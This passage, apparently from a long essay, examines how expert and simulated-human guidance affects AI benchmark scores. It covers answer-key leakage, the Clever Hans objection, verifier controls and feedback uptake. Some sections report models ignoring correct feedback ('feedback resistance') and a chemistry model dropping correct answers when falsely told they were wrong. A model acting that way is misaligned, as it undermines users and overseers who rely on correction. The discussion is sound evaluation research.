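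With correct guidance, GPT-4.1's accuracy on research tasks rose from 13.3 to 66.7 percent, the largest gain in the experiment. That is 16 more tasks out of 30, a gain too large to be chance, though the set is small. GPT-4.1 also graded the results, since no program can test a research plan. Human reviewers checked a sample of 79 scenarios and passed 91 percent, but they judged whether the tasks were sound, not whether the grading was correct.

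A further experiment comes closer to separating the effect of supplying facts from the effect of checking output. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one kind of help at a time and measured how many of the tasks it had failed without guidance it could then solve. On tasks where the agent lacked facts, asking questions recovered 48 percent of the failures and receiving comments 44 percent. On tasks that require repeated checking of the output, comments recovered 31 percent and questions only 14 percent. Checking therefore seems to help separately from supplying facts, at least on tasks that need it.

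The option to ask for approval, with no other help, recovered 33 percent of the failures on tasks with missing facts. The simulated person's decisions may have contained some of the facts, or many of these tasks might have succeeded on any second attempt. In four of the five categories where recovery was measured, the best single kind of help recovered more failures than all three kinds offered together, though some of the differences are small.

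### Help that arrives unasked

Wu and colleagues compared equal partnership with the agent-assisted level only for GPT-4.1, and only in programming and research. With volunteered information, the success rate rose from 52.2 to 63.5 percent in programming and from 66.7 to 70.0 percent in research, where the gain was one task. But the agent's instructions also changed, with high priority for unsolicited input and stricter approval rules at A4, so the difference between the two levels is not due to the volunteered information alone.

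Across the two domains, the change led GPT-4.1 to solve 27 tasks it had failed under equal partnership and to fail 13 it had solved. In programming, it gained 19 tasks and lost 6. In research, it gained 8 and lost 7, so the outcome changed on half of the 30 tasks for a net gain of one.

A language model then examined the 13 broken tasks and assigned each a cause. It attributed seven to premature intervention, where the information came before the agent could use it well, and six to redundant or distracting input. Six of the seven premature interventions were in research tasks, and five of the six cases of redundant or distracting input were in programming tasks. The model assigned no tasks to the other available causes, which were misleading input, misuse of the input by the agent, and unrelated failure.

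If the audit is right, information that was not misleading can still make a model fail. This is plausible because the simulated person delivered it at a set turn, regardless of what the agent was doing. But I would not put much trust in the exact split. With only one run per setting, the agent would probably have failed a few of the 13 tasks anyway, and a judge explaining a failure from a single run may well attribute it to the most visible change.

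### The gain depends on who plays the human

The size of the gain also depends on the model that plays the human. On a subset of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 15.0 percent alone. It solved 26.7 percent when another copy of GPT-4.1 played the human, 30.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 33.3 percent with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.0 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The gains ranged from 11.7 to 25.0 points. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the model tested, it gained 3.4 points with a copy of itself as the human and 13.4 points with GPT-4.1.

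Wu and colleagues conclude that using GPT-4.1 as the simulated human did not inflate their main results. This seems right, since it produced the smallest gain when GPT-4.1 was also the agent. But GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout, so this experiment can't rule out bias in the grading.

The simulated person's manner also affected the success rate. In programming, Wu and colleagues had the simulated person act as a passive novice, a detailed senior reviewer or an impatient "speed hacker", with the same knowledge and permissions in each role. The success rate varied by 21.8 points between roles, more than the 13.0 points GPT-4.1 had gained from having a human at all. The range was 33.4 points in research and 63.0 in bargaining, but below 7 in each customer-service domain. An evaluation with a single simulated person therefore measures the gain from that person, who may not behave as real people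 do.

### Replacing earlier steps with correct ones

The quality of the help in HAS-Bench varies because a model improvises it. Some evaluations avoid this by using an answer key. The tester scores each step, then replaces it with the correct version before the model being tested continues.

This procedure resembles a training method called teacher forcing, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text. Its input is always the true text up to that point, even if the model would have written something else. When the model is in use, there is no true text to continue. Its output becomes part of its next input, and this repeats until the answer is complete (Amo Alonso and Pavone, *Controllable AI*, 2026). A mistake therefore stays in the input for the rest of the answer.

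Error propagation, the spread of an early mistake to later steps, can happen in two ways. First, a later step can use a wrong result. If a program computes a force incorrectly in step two, a correctly written step three will still give the wrong acceleration. Second, the model can become less reliable after a mistake. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of symbolic sequences, notes that after a wrong prediction the model may face a context unlike those in the test data. The accuracy measured on correct histories then no longer applies.

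*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when it can see its own earlier ones. On a long, simple task, the model performed significantly better when it saw only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its old errors. This works only if the model doesn't need the older turns. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

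A larger model doesn't necessarily help, but more reasoning may. The same study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning did not depend on size and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. So for current reasoning models, wrong intermediate results may be the more important of the two problems. Reasoning about the next step doesn't correct a wrong number from an earlier step unless the model goes back and checks it.

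Giving a model correct earlier steps can raise the share of steps it gets right, because its mistakes don't carry over into later steps. It should do little to raise the share of tasks in which the model gets every step right by itself, because a single mistake fails the task even if it is corrected afterwards. Guided scores for single steps and for whole tasks can therefore differ a great deal in the same test.

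### SciCode, then and now

*SciCode* allows this kind of replacement, but its main results from July 2024 use the harder setting, in which the model continues from its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, solved 26.0 percent of the subproblems but only 4.6 percent of the main problems, or three of 65. A main problem counts as solved only if all its subproblems are correct and the combined program works.

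Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, both because the models are old and because the benchmark was flawed. *SciCode-Verified* found 192 defects across 58 of the 64 remaining main problems, each of which could make the benchmark reject a correct solution. Some reference answers were wrong, but more often the reference answer depended on a convention that the task did not specify, such as a sign or the starting index. The 2024 scores therefore don't show how many failures came from accumulated errors and how many from the benchmark.

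A faulty reference is especially harmful in a test that replaces earlier steps. The tester marks a correct step as wrong, then gives the model the faulty version to build on. All models receive the same faulty version, so the error also caps their scores at the same level and makes them look more alike than they are.

Twelve recent models solve between 84 and 98 percent of the subproblems once the defects are repaired, up from 45 to 60 percent. *SciCode-Verified* describes a protocol in which each step may call the reference functions for earlier steps, so a model's mistakes need not affect later steps. For these scores, the models also received another form of expert help, a written explanation of the scientific background for each step.

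Five of the models were also tested without that explanation. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.1 to 82.6 percent on subproblems and from 90.6 to 65.6 percent on main problems. On subproblems, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 97.2 to 80.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 from 92.3 to 81.9 percent. Every model's accuracy fell more on main problems, by 20 to 36 points, because a main problem counts as failed if any of its subproblems is failed.

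The background explanation served some of the same purposes as feedback, although the model receives it before starting and nobody checks the work. *SciCode-Verified* examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three leading models failed without the explanation and passed with it. In one, on the scattering of light, the models lacked a specialised fact. In another, on a numerical method for differential equations, the task stated an unusual version of the equations, and all three models silently replaced it with the textbook version. The task included the right equations with or without the explanation, but repeating them at the point of use was enough to get the models to follow them. In a third, the models knew the method but made small bookkeeping errors, such as halving a half-step twice, which the explanation helped them avoid.

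### When a correct history helps less than expected

In *OmniAssistBench*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested correct histories in a very different setting, where models watch a video and help the person in it, for example by naming the next step in a recipe. Some of the benchmark's 300 videos have a single question, and others have a series of turns. For the videos with several turns, they gave open-source models a history in which correct answers replaced all the model's earlier replies.

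Correct guidance raised scores in some cases, but Sun and colleagues report that the improvement was "not always obvious". The scores should have risen clearly if early mistakes caused most of the later ones. The models quickly picked up the style of the correct answers, which were shorter than their own, but failed to connect the content of those answers with what the video showed.

Some of the improvements may not reflect better understanding. The grading penalises redundant information, so a model can score higher just by copying a shorter style.

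The test's design may also explain the small effect. A real user who gets bad advice may do the wrong thing, and the assistant then has to deal with the consequences. In OmniAssistBench, the next clip shows the person continuing along the intended path, whatever the model said. If the model gives a wrong answer about a recipe, the error stays in the conversation, but the dish still turns out as planned. The ordinary test therefore already removes most of the consequences of a mistake, and correcting the history removes only the rest.

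Limited memory also restricts how much correct guidance can help. The Qwen models can hold only about 80 seconds of video, while the videos that follow a process over several turns average about 250 seconds. When the input gets too long, the oldest part of the interaction drops out. By the fifth turn, a model may have lost the correct answer from the first turn, or the video that answer refers to, so the answer can no longer help.

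### Finding the step that fails

Correct intermediate results can also show where a model goes wrong. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) used them to find out what they had achieved by training Qwen2.5-72B further on the manuals for JP1, a Hitachi software product. They tested the model on ten real technical questions from customers that were too hard for the service desk and went to the product's experts.

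The model has to recall the relevant facts, draw conclusions from them, and write an answer. In the first of three settings, it does all of this itself. In the second, the prompt contains the relevant passages from the manuals, so the model only has to reason and write. In the third, the prompt contains the correct conclusions, and the model only has to write them up.

Comparing scores between neighbouring settings shows whether the model fails at recall, reasoning or writing, which a single guided score would not. If supplying the facts raises the score, the model was failing to recall them. If supplying the conclusions raises it further, the model was failing to reason from the facts. Any remaining gap below 100 percent comes from errors in writing the answer.

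The specially trained model answered 39 percent of questions correctly without help, about the same as the original model with the facts in its prompt. Giving the trained model the correct conclusions raised its score considerably but did not eliminate errors, so it still had trouble both reaching conclusions and writing answers from them. GPT-4o, which had no special training on the product, scored above 90 percent when given the conclusions.

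GPT-4o's score above 90 percent should be read with care, because the conclusions it received contain much of the answer. In a pilot study, an older version of GPT-4 received the conclusions and still failed three of the ten questions. Tsunokake and colleagues then added advice on how to construct the explanation and what to emphasise. The score shows that GPT-4o can turn an expert's conclusions and advice into a complete reply, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would do with an expert who only pointed out its mistakes.

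The grading is also more lenient than a customer's would be. A language model checks whether each answer contains the required information, and its verdict differed from an expert's in only three of 100 cases, but it doesn't check for false statements. An expert who read the specially trained model's unaided answers to the ten questions judged four useless and six useful but containing misinformation. The expert rated the answers higher when the prompt included the correct conclusions.

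### Which models gain most

The five models in HAS-Bench had the same tasks and the same simulated person, yet the gain on research tasks ranged from nothing to 53 points. The amount of human input doesn't explain the difference. In programming, the simulated person contributed 41 percent of the steps in Llama-3.1-8B's runs, more than for any other model, but only 36 percent of those runs produced something that could be graded. In research, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a plan for 87 percent of the tasks but rarely consulted the person, and none of its plans passed.

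For models able to use it, correct guidance raised accuracy more than switching to a stronger model did. GPT-4.1-mini with guidance solved 44.3 percent of programming tasks and 40.0 percent of research tasks, compared with 39.1 and 13.3 percent for GPT-4.1 alone. Guidance also changed the ranking of models. Claude Sonnet 4 was 13 points behind GPT-4.1 in programming when both worked alone, but level with it when both had guidance. Unguided scores are therefore an unreliable way to predict which model will do best with an expert.

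All five models are old by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B came out in 2024 and the others in 2025. Newer models should be better at asking questions and using the answers, which would increase the gain, but they also fail fewer tasks, so they have less room to improve. On the repaired version of SciCode, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 98.3 percent of the subproblems when it has the scientific background, so further guidance could add at most 1.7 points. GPT-5.5 without the background still fails 17 percent of them. The average gain of 8.4 points was measured with five models and one simulated person, and there is no good reason to expect a current model to gain the same amount, even on the same tasks.

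## How much of the gain comes from the expert's own knowledge?

GPT-4.1's success rate on research tasks rose by 53 points when it could consult a simulated person. In some of those tasks, the person knew a requirement that the model couldn't see, so part of the gain may have come from the person's knowledge. The same problem arises whenever the simulated expert has the answer. A model can get the same guided score whether the expert points out errors or dictates the solution, although the model does far more of the work in the first case. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask how much of the answer the feedback could have contained.

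### How much feedback can reveal

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A message that can take M different forms carries at most log₂ M bits, so a single verdict carries at most one. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so a loop of up to k verdicts has only k + 1 possible outcomes, because the verifier either accepts one of the k outputs or rejects them all. The loop therefore carries at most log₂(k + 1) bits, or 2.6 bits for k = 5. It reaches this limit only if all the outcomes are equally likely. For a model that succeeds on 30 percent of independent tries, the average for k = 5 is 2.4 bits.

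Whether 2.4 bits is a lot depends on how much information the answer contains. The answer to a question with four equally likely options contains two bits, and three verdicts can supply both, which is why a guesser always succeeds within four tries. A long program contains thousands of bits, so five verdicts can't specify it. The model has to write a correct program itself, and the verdicts only identify which attempt is correct. This can still help a great deal, since the 2.4 bits raise accuracy from 30 to 83 percent.

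An expert who locates the error reveals more than one who only accepts or rejects the output. Suppose an output has ten steps and the expert names the first wrong one. Each rejection then has ten possible forms, so a loop of five tries has 111,111 possible histories instead of six. This raises the limit on what the expert can reveal from 2.6 to 16.8 bits. A correction can reveal even more. A four-digit number carries up to 13.3 bits, and a correction can contain the whole answer.

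An expert can also reveal information by staying silent. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), helpers watched a student reason through brain teasers and could interrupt. On the six questions the student would have got right alone, language models interrupted at a rate of 0.72 under standard conditions and never when they had full information. People interrupted at about the same rate in both conditions (0.37 and 0.40), sometimes just to praise the student. If a stand-in with an answer key interrupts only when the work is going wrong, its silence signals that the work is right so far.

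### Answer keys in the self-correction dispute

Early work on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answers, shows how easily researchers can overlook a few bits of information from an answer key. Two of the 2023 methods that Huang, Chen and colleagues tested, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Removing the key had the same effect on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, as on the questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent when the key was used to decide when to stop, but fell to 74.7 percent when the model revised twice without it. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent with the key and fell to 89.0 percent without it.

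The gains depended entirely on using the answer key to decide when to stop each run, even though those decisions carried at most 1.6 bits of information per problem. A run could end only after the first answer, after one revision or after two.

Feedback can also include part of the task description. In one experiment that Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instructions didn't clearly state that it had to use all of them, but the later feedback did. With the original instructions, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When the instructions stated the requirement from the start, the first attempt reached 81.8 percent, and self-correction reduced that to 75.1 percent. An expert in a guided test can likewise get undeserved credit for supplying a requirement that the task description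 left out.

The dispute continued with *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), whose title takes the opposite side. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods, including some with outside help, could raise accuracy on complex reasoning but added little for models that already reason at length before answering. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect may vary by task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two existing methods for training models to correct themselves, SCoRe and S2R. The early results still don't show that a model can find its own mistakes, because those gains needed the answer key.

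In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared five models with people who weren't experts. Both answered a question and then saw it again with their earlier answer and no new information. On mathematics questions with four options, the people's average accuracy rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent, while each model's accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points.

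Tao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to a lack of outside information, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the people had none either. A second look gives the reviser time to redo a calculation or notice a slip, and the people evidently used that time better than the models did. They also rarely made the models' answers worse when revising them. A human expert may therefore improve a model's work by examining it carefully, without knowing the answer in advance. Most of these models date from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

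### The Clever Hans objection

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse failed. In effect, the questioner gave a verdict after each tap, and the horse stopped when the verdict was "correct". The timing of that cue supplied the entire answer, which is 4.3 bits for a sum with 20 possible answers.

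Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, applied the comparison to people who prompt a language model repeatedly until it gets a problem right. In this view "the LLM is merely generating guesses", and the person, who can tell right answers from wrong ones, steers it to the solution, perhaps without meaning to. The person then deserves the credit for the accuracy, and repeated prompting is of doubtful use when the person can't check the answer.

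For any such experiment, Kambhampati asks whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again.

Kambhampati also supplies the main reply to the objection. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a joint system in which a language model suggests plans and an external verifier checks them. Verification is legitimate in such a system because the results are credited to the model and verifier together, and the verifier is still present when people use the system.

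A model's score with a verifier's guidance is a fair estimate of what the two can do together on new problems if the verifier can do its job without knowing the solution. A program that checks a plan meets this condition, because it only has to work through the actions one by one and see whether each is possible and whether they reach the goal. If the verifier needs an answer key, as Clever Hans's questioner needed to know the sum, it can't help with problems that nobody has solved yet. In either case, the score doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

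Kambhampati also claimed more broadly that language models retrieve plausible text and don't reason, though the point about credit doesn't depend on this claim. The evidence for it came from models up to GPT-4, and later models have produced research-level proofs that make it hard to defend.

### What different kinds of advice are worth

Giving a model advice before it starts a task separates the effect of the expert's knowledge from the effect of the expert's checking. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra three kinds of advice on 40 cases. In each case, the model has to convince a verifier program of a claim by exchanging messages with it under fixed rules. For example, to show that two networks differ in structure, the model has to repeatedly identify which one the verifier has secretly picked and relabelled. If the networks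 had the same structure, the model could only guess.

Without advice, the model passed 9 of the 40 cases. An "engineer" prompt with practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised this to 14. A "student" prompt with a general method left it at 9. An "expert" prompt, which described how the particular problem was constructed and gave a strategy for it, raised it to 22. Three runs without advice averaged 9.3 passes with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise to 14, let alone 22.

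With the general advice, the model chose better methods but didn't carry them through, and its score didn't change. For the problem of the two networks, the advice was to look for an invariant, a property that relabelling leaves unchanged. Across all 40 cases, the number of runs with an inadequate method fell from 24 to 18, but the number that failed despite a broadly correct method rose from 7 to 13. The practical tips reduced the share of runs with execution errors from 45.0 to 37.5 percent.

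The 13 extra passes with expert advice overstate what an ordinary expert could contribute. Each problem contains a special structure that makes it solvable in the time allowed, and the tester normally hides this structure from the model. A mathematician seeing the problem for the first time would also have to discover the structure, but the simulated expert reveals it to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model in the same family, passed 21.0 of the 40 cases on average without advice, so the advice helped about as much as switching to a better model would.

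### Flagging errors without giving the answer

In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built a checker for mathematics that doesn't have the answer, so it can't leak it to the language model being tested. As the model writes its solution, the checker picks out each equation and compares the numerical values of the two sides. If they differ, it deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a short note that the line is wrong, sometimes with the two values. The model then has to repair the step itself.

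The program checks each equation separately, without the problem statement, so it misses misread questions, unsuitable strategies, and correct calculations from false premises. It raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among the answers in which the program found an error, and hardly changed among the rest.

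For the model that gained most, Qwen3-30B, about 82 percent of the net gain came from problems it solved in some but not all of its unguided runs. The checker mostly helped the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Elimelech and colleagues compared checked runs only with uninterrupted ones, so some of the gain may come from the interruption itself, which makes the model go over a step again.

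*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, including Kambhampati, 2026) had earlier applied a similar idea to tasks governed by written rules. Claude Opus 4.7 reads a policy, such as a telephone company's customer service handbook, and writes a program for each rule. These programs check the agent's actions as it works and give it feedback when an action breaks a rule.

On 114 telephone-company tasks, Qwen3-30B scored 32.2 percent alone and 42.1 percent with checks based on the handbook. The score rose to 71.1 percent when Bhat and colleagues added rules learned from a few earlier runs. It reached 87.7 percent with a further check, in which a small language model read the customer's request and listed the actions the agent should take.

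Most of the gain came from knowledge that wasn't in the handbook. For example, the handbook allowed an agent to add at most two gigabytes of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly two. Such a rule shows what the benchmark accepts, though it doesn't give the answer to any one task. If the earlier runs came from the same tasks, some of the 29 points gained from the added rules came from indirect knowledge of the answer key. The list of expected actions reveals more of the answers, and feedback that names an action the agent left out corrects the error as well as flagging it.

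A separate comparison kept the checkers' knowledge the same and changed only when they gave feedback. With four attempts per problem, the model solved 97.9 percent of a set of mazes when the checkers could interrupt its reasoning, and 88.8 percent when they examined only finished answers. On a set of programming tasks, the figures were 76.5 and 64.0 percent. Earlier feedback gives the model more chances to use what the checkers know, so the gain from the same expert knowledge depends on when the model receives it.

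### Guidance, verification and generation

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, split an expert's contribution into three factors. Their theory describes a system that generates candidate discoveries, verifies them, and learns from those it accepts. The amplification factor is the expected number of new, valid discoveries with an expert's help divided by the number without it. When discoveries are rare enough that duplicates hardly matter, it is approximately

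amplification = guidance × verification × generation

The guidance factor measures how much more often the model proposes something new and valid after the expert suggests a direction. The verification factor measures how much more often the system accepts such a proposal when the expert helps check it. The generation factor accounts for the expert's own proposals.

Suppose the model makes 10,000 proposals, of which 0.1 percent are new and valid, and the system recognises 60 percent of those, giving six discoveries. An expert suggests a better direction, which raises the 0.1 percent to 0.5, and helps with checking, which raises the 60 percent to 90. That gives 45 discoveries, and the expert's own ideas add another 4.5. The expert therefore multiplies the number of discoveries by 8.25, which is the product of a guidance factor of 5, a verification factor of 1.5 and a generation factor of 1.1.

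This division of credit is more an accounting method than evidence, since its factors follow almost directly from the definitions. The verification factor counts the valid proposals that an expert saves from rejection but omits the wrong ones that the expert catches, an important contribution that the theory treats separately. If the model would never have found anything valid without guidance, the guidance factor is infinite and the credit can't be divided. Avestimehr and colleagues call the framework stylised, but it is still useful for describing who did what in real cases.

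A recent mathematical result depended heavily on human guidance. AdaBoost is a standard machine-learning algorithm that repeatedly changes the weights of its training examples. In 2012, researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) presents a counterexample found through more than 100 queries over about two weeks. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised them. Humans chose which directions to pursue and, after several failed proofs, pushed towards a disproof.

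Even here, the credit is hard to divide. In its fifth summary, Claude narrowed the problem to two approaches, a counterexample built from two systems that settle down at incompatible rates and a proof that depended on a condition Claude thought was probably false. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the construction after it was given the first approach and told to pursue the disproof.

The human direction was a choice between two paths, which a model had framed. That choice carried one bit of information, but it mattered a great deal. Nobody knew the answer in advance, so the direction couldn't have leaked it as an answer key would. People also contributed more than a month of verification. Wang made no controlled comparison, so it is unclear whether the models would have found the counterexample without the instruction.

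*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, presents a system that works without human direction once it has a problem. Some of its agents plan and write proofs, and others check the proofs without seeing the reasoning that led to them. The researchers asked seven experts for research problems with no known solution and collected 18. The system solved five, and the experts judged three of the results comparable to work published in established specialist journals.

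The experts still chose the problems, stated them precisely and checked the proofs. In one configuration, the system's own verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with it on all 17, so very little of this success came from human verification. If the 17 were independent, the true share of wrong proofs among those the verifier accepts could still be as high as 16 percent.

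*QED* shows that research-level work doesn't always require steering, though an expert's suggestion might have helped with some of the 13 problems that remained unsolved. The AdaBoost problem and the *QED* problems differ in difficulty, and different systems worked on them, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of steering. To measure that effect, a tester would have to run one system on the same open problems with and without steering.

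### Controls that separate the contributions

A tester can remove the content of feedback to see whether it matters. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) did this in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* for graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 networks in one try, and nearly 40 with a program to check its work and up to 15 rounds of feedback.

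The program reported every error, only the first error, or only that the colouring was wrong. A typical network had 24 connections, so a full list of errors could carry up to 24 bits, compared with one for the bare verdict. Yet the differences in the results were insignificant. When GPT-4 instead produced 15 separate colourings and the program picked out any correct one, it also solved 40. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) gives the general reason for making this comparison, which is that the feedback may be unnecessary if repeated sampling achieves the same gain.

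The program's verdicts, however, were essential. When GPT-4 judged its own colourings, it solved only one network. It had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 networks, but it never recognised one. The gain in this experiment therefore came from extra tries and a reliable stopping rule, and GPT-4 made no measurable use of the details in the feedback. Current models may use such details much better, so a tester can't assume this result still holds and has to rerun the control.

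Because the program sends "Try again" only after a wrong answer, the message reveals that there is an error, though not where it is. To remove that information too, the tester has to send the message whether or not the answer is right. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) makes a similar separation by changing the conversational pressure on a model while keeping the evidence fixed. If the model changes its answer, it is reacting to the pressure, not to new evidence.

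Another control pairs the same expert with a weaker model. If the expert is supplying the answers, the weaker model should do almost as well as the stronger one. The table shows this comparison for both checking systems on the telephone-company tasks, with the full set of checks for *interwhen*. The last column gives the share of each model's unguided failures that the checker removed, after subtracting any new failures.

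| Checker | Model | Alone | With checker | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimelech and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 2% |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 5% |
| | Qwen3-30B (instruct) | 62.4% | 68.0% | 15% |
| Bhat and colleagues | Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 32.2% | 87.7% | 82% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 84.3% | 70% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 71.5% | 94.7% | 81% |

The equation checker helped the weakest model least, although that model had the most failures to repair. The gains from this checker depend on what the model can do after the checker flags a line as wrong. With the rule checkers, the weakest model scored above Claude Haiku 4.5 and within seven points of GPT-5.4 mini, and the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 39 points to 10. This suggests that the rule checkers supplied much of the ability to solve these tasks.

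The control is less informative when the weaker model gains nothing, because the expert may have revealed very little or the model may have been unable to use what it was told. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, didn't improve on programming or research tasks, even though the simulated person in those tasks gave other models a great deal of help.

The remaining control is to have the simulated expert do the task alone. This is pointless when the expert has an answer key, because it will score 100 percent, but much more useful when it has none. In the MarkovSim experiments, for example, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 16 of 18 runs passed. If Opus could have passed as many by building the simulations itself, we could learn little from the pair's score about what Sonnet contributed.

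Kambhampati's group ran this control with people in the first version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Of the 22 people who had a language model's suggestion to work from, 18 (82 percent) produced a correct plan, compared with 17 of another 23 (74 percent) who planned alone. Most of the 82 percent therefore reflects what people could already do without the model, and with groups this small, the eight-point difference could easily be chance.

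## Why do models still fail when the guidance is correct?

A correct comment from an expert raises a model's score only if the model uses it. Uptake is how often a model correctly uses feedback that is itself correct. Suppose a model solves a share p of its tasks alone and receives one correct comment on each failure, which it turns into a correct output with probability u. Its guided accuracy is then

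p + (1 − p)u

A model that solves 30 percent of its tasks alone and has an uptake of 50 percent scores 65 percent, the same as a model that solves 60 percent alone and has an uptake of 12.5 percent.

### How a correct comment leads to a wrong revision

Suppose a pump adds 12 litres of water a minute to an empty 240-litre tank, a leak removes 2 litres a minute, and the pump costs 3 cents a minute to run. A model asked for the cost of filling the tank adds the two rates, gets 14 litres a minute, and arrives at 17.1 minutes and 51 cents. The expert replies that the leak removes water, so the model should subtract its rate. The correct net rate is 10 litres a minute, so filling the tank takes 24 minutes and costs 72 cents.

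The model may ignore the comment and calculate with 14 litres again. It may fix the flagged error but make a new one, such as getting the 24 minutes right and then misreading the price as 2 cents, which gives 48 cents. Or it may carry the old error forward, writing "10 litres a minute" but keeping the 17.1 minutes from its first draft. A tester who grades only the final answer can't distinguish this last failure from ignoring the comment, because both give 51 cents.

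All of these failures occur in practice. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models that admit a mistake and then repeat it in the same step. The guidelines for human annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) use the label "regression" for revisions that fix the flagged problem but severely break another part, such as a reply that now has the right tone but the wrong answer.

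A model can also repeat an error because the error is still in the transcript. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. When a failed call and its error message stayed in the transcript, every model became more likely to write that exact call again. The models' most likely output reproduced the failed call exactly on 19 percent of the items, compared with 0 percent before the failure. Most of the effect came from the failed call being there, whatever the error message said.

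A model can also change its answer without making good use of the feedback. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers, depending on the training stage, and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones.

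### Feedback Friction

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how much nearly ideal feedback could help models. Three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions from nine sets, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini simulated the feedback by explaining what had gone wrong after each incorrect answer. It had access to the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, for five of the nine sets, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation included it. Each model had up to ten rounds to get a question right.

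Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with that of an ideal model that uses all the feedback. The ideal model scores below 100 percent where the feedback was faulty. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percent below the ideal on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to a handful of them.

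The levelling off is more informative than the size of the gap. If uptake were 50 percent on every question, only about one in 500 initial failures would remain unsolved after nine comments. Uptake must therefore have been close to zero on some questions, even if it was high on average.

Models could have avoided some of these failures without knowing the subject. GPQA questions have four options, so even guessing would lead to a score of 100 percent if the model never repeated a rejected option. Llama-4-Maverick reached only 85.9 percent with verdicts alone and 96.5 percent with detailed comments. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, models often stuck to one or two options even after being told they were wrong.

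Another model, o4-mini, classified the questions that the two Claude models never solved. It attributed 63 to 100 percent of them, depending on the question set, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of its labels in a sample. However, this category includes both models that disregard a comment and models that try to follow it but can't. No model exceeded 20 percent accuracy on multiplication using the rules of an unfamiliar number system, probably because the models couldn't do the arithmetic.

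Resistance can also be justified. In one published example, Llama-4-Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. GPT-4.1 mini told Llama to identify the crop that was the real catalyst. Llama answered wheat again, this time calling it the catalyst. Most histories start the Green Revolution with wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may have been wrong.

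Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested four explanations for the resistance, and none held up:

- Overconfidence: the probability a model assigned to its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct it.
- Familiarity: models were no more resistant on subjects with many Wikipedia page views, which they had presumably seen more often in training.
- Complexity: the number of reasoning steps a problem required made little difference.
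- Unusually hard questions: different models got stuck on different questions.

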